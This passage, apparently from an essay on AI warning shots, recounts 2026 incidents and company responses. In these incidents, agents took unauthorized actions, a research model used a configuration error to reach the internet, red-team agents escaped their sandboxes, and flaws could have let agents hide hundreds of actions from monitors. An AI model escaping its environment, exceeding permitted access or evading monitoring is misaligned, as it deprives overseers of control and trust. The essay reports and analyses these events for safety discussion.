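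These incidents fit Barak's expectation that AI systems would do visible harm long before they could threaten everyone. But the harm was visible only to those who looked for it. Anthropic had to search its old records, and for about four months other companies had no public report of the Gemini incidents to learn from.

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The pause in part of its reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had previously said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic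 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), so either it had not followed them or they were not enough.

About three weeks after OpenAI's restart, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and stopped again, this time suspending both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. Before resuming on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restricted internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. The company says it found no route that agents could trivially have exploited while hiding from its monitors.

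The September incident can count for or against the idea that people learn from lesser mistakes. An agent had again gone beyond its permitted environment, so the August work was incomplete. But the access was limited, and the second response was more thorough than the first. Most of the repairs concerned what agents could reach, not why they tried to reach it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable model to find a gap that no test had covered. However, OpenAI's decision in the same month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra addressed the model's conduct before any customer could use it.

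On 22 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses, which they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. While such gaps exist, a fall in recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason as in Karnofsky's story. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents that made the news were a small part of the total.

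One of the flaws that OpenAI found during its tests shows how a repair can fail to reach the people who need it. In February, programmers had fixed the cause in the source code of Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, before anyone knew it was a security risk. They did not release a new version at the time, so users of the released version still had the flaw until OpenAI reported it.

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next model to meet a higher standard of alignment and security, not because of any incident. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026)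 reports that the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, suspended the general release of new ones and removed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities from its internal systems. In the model of four warnings, only precautions like these, which don't wait for a warning, can reduce the 5%.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It adds that the company kept releasing products, including two models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds had to buy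 them that day. The delay may therefore have cost Anthropic little, which makes it poor evidence of what the company would do if a warning called for something expensive.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. ABC News reports that METR based this on internal data and interviews with staff. If the harm in the earlier example also grew twice as fast, then by the time a safeguard was ready, accidents would be 10,000 times as large instead of a hundred times.
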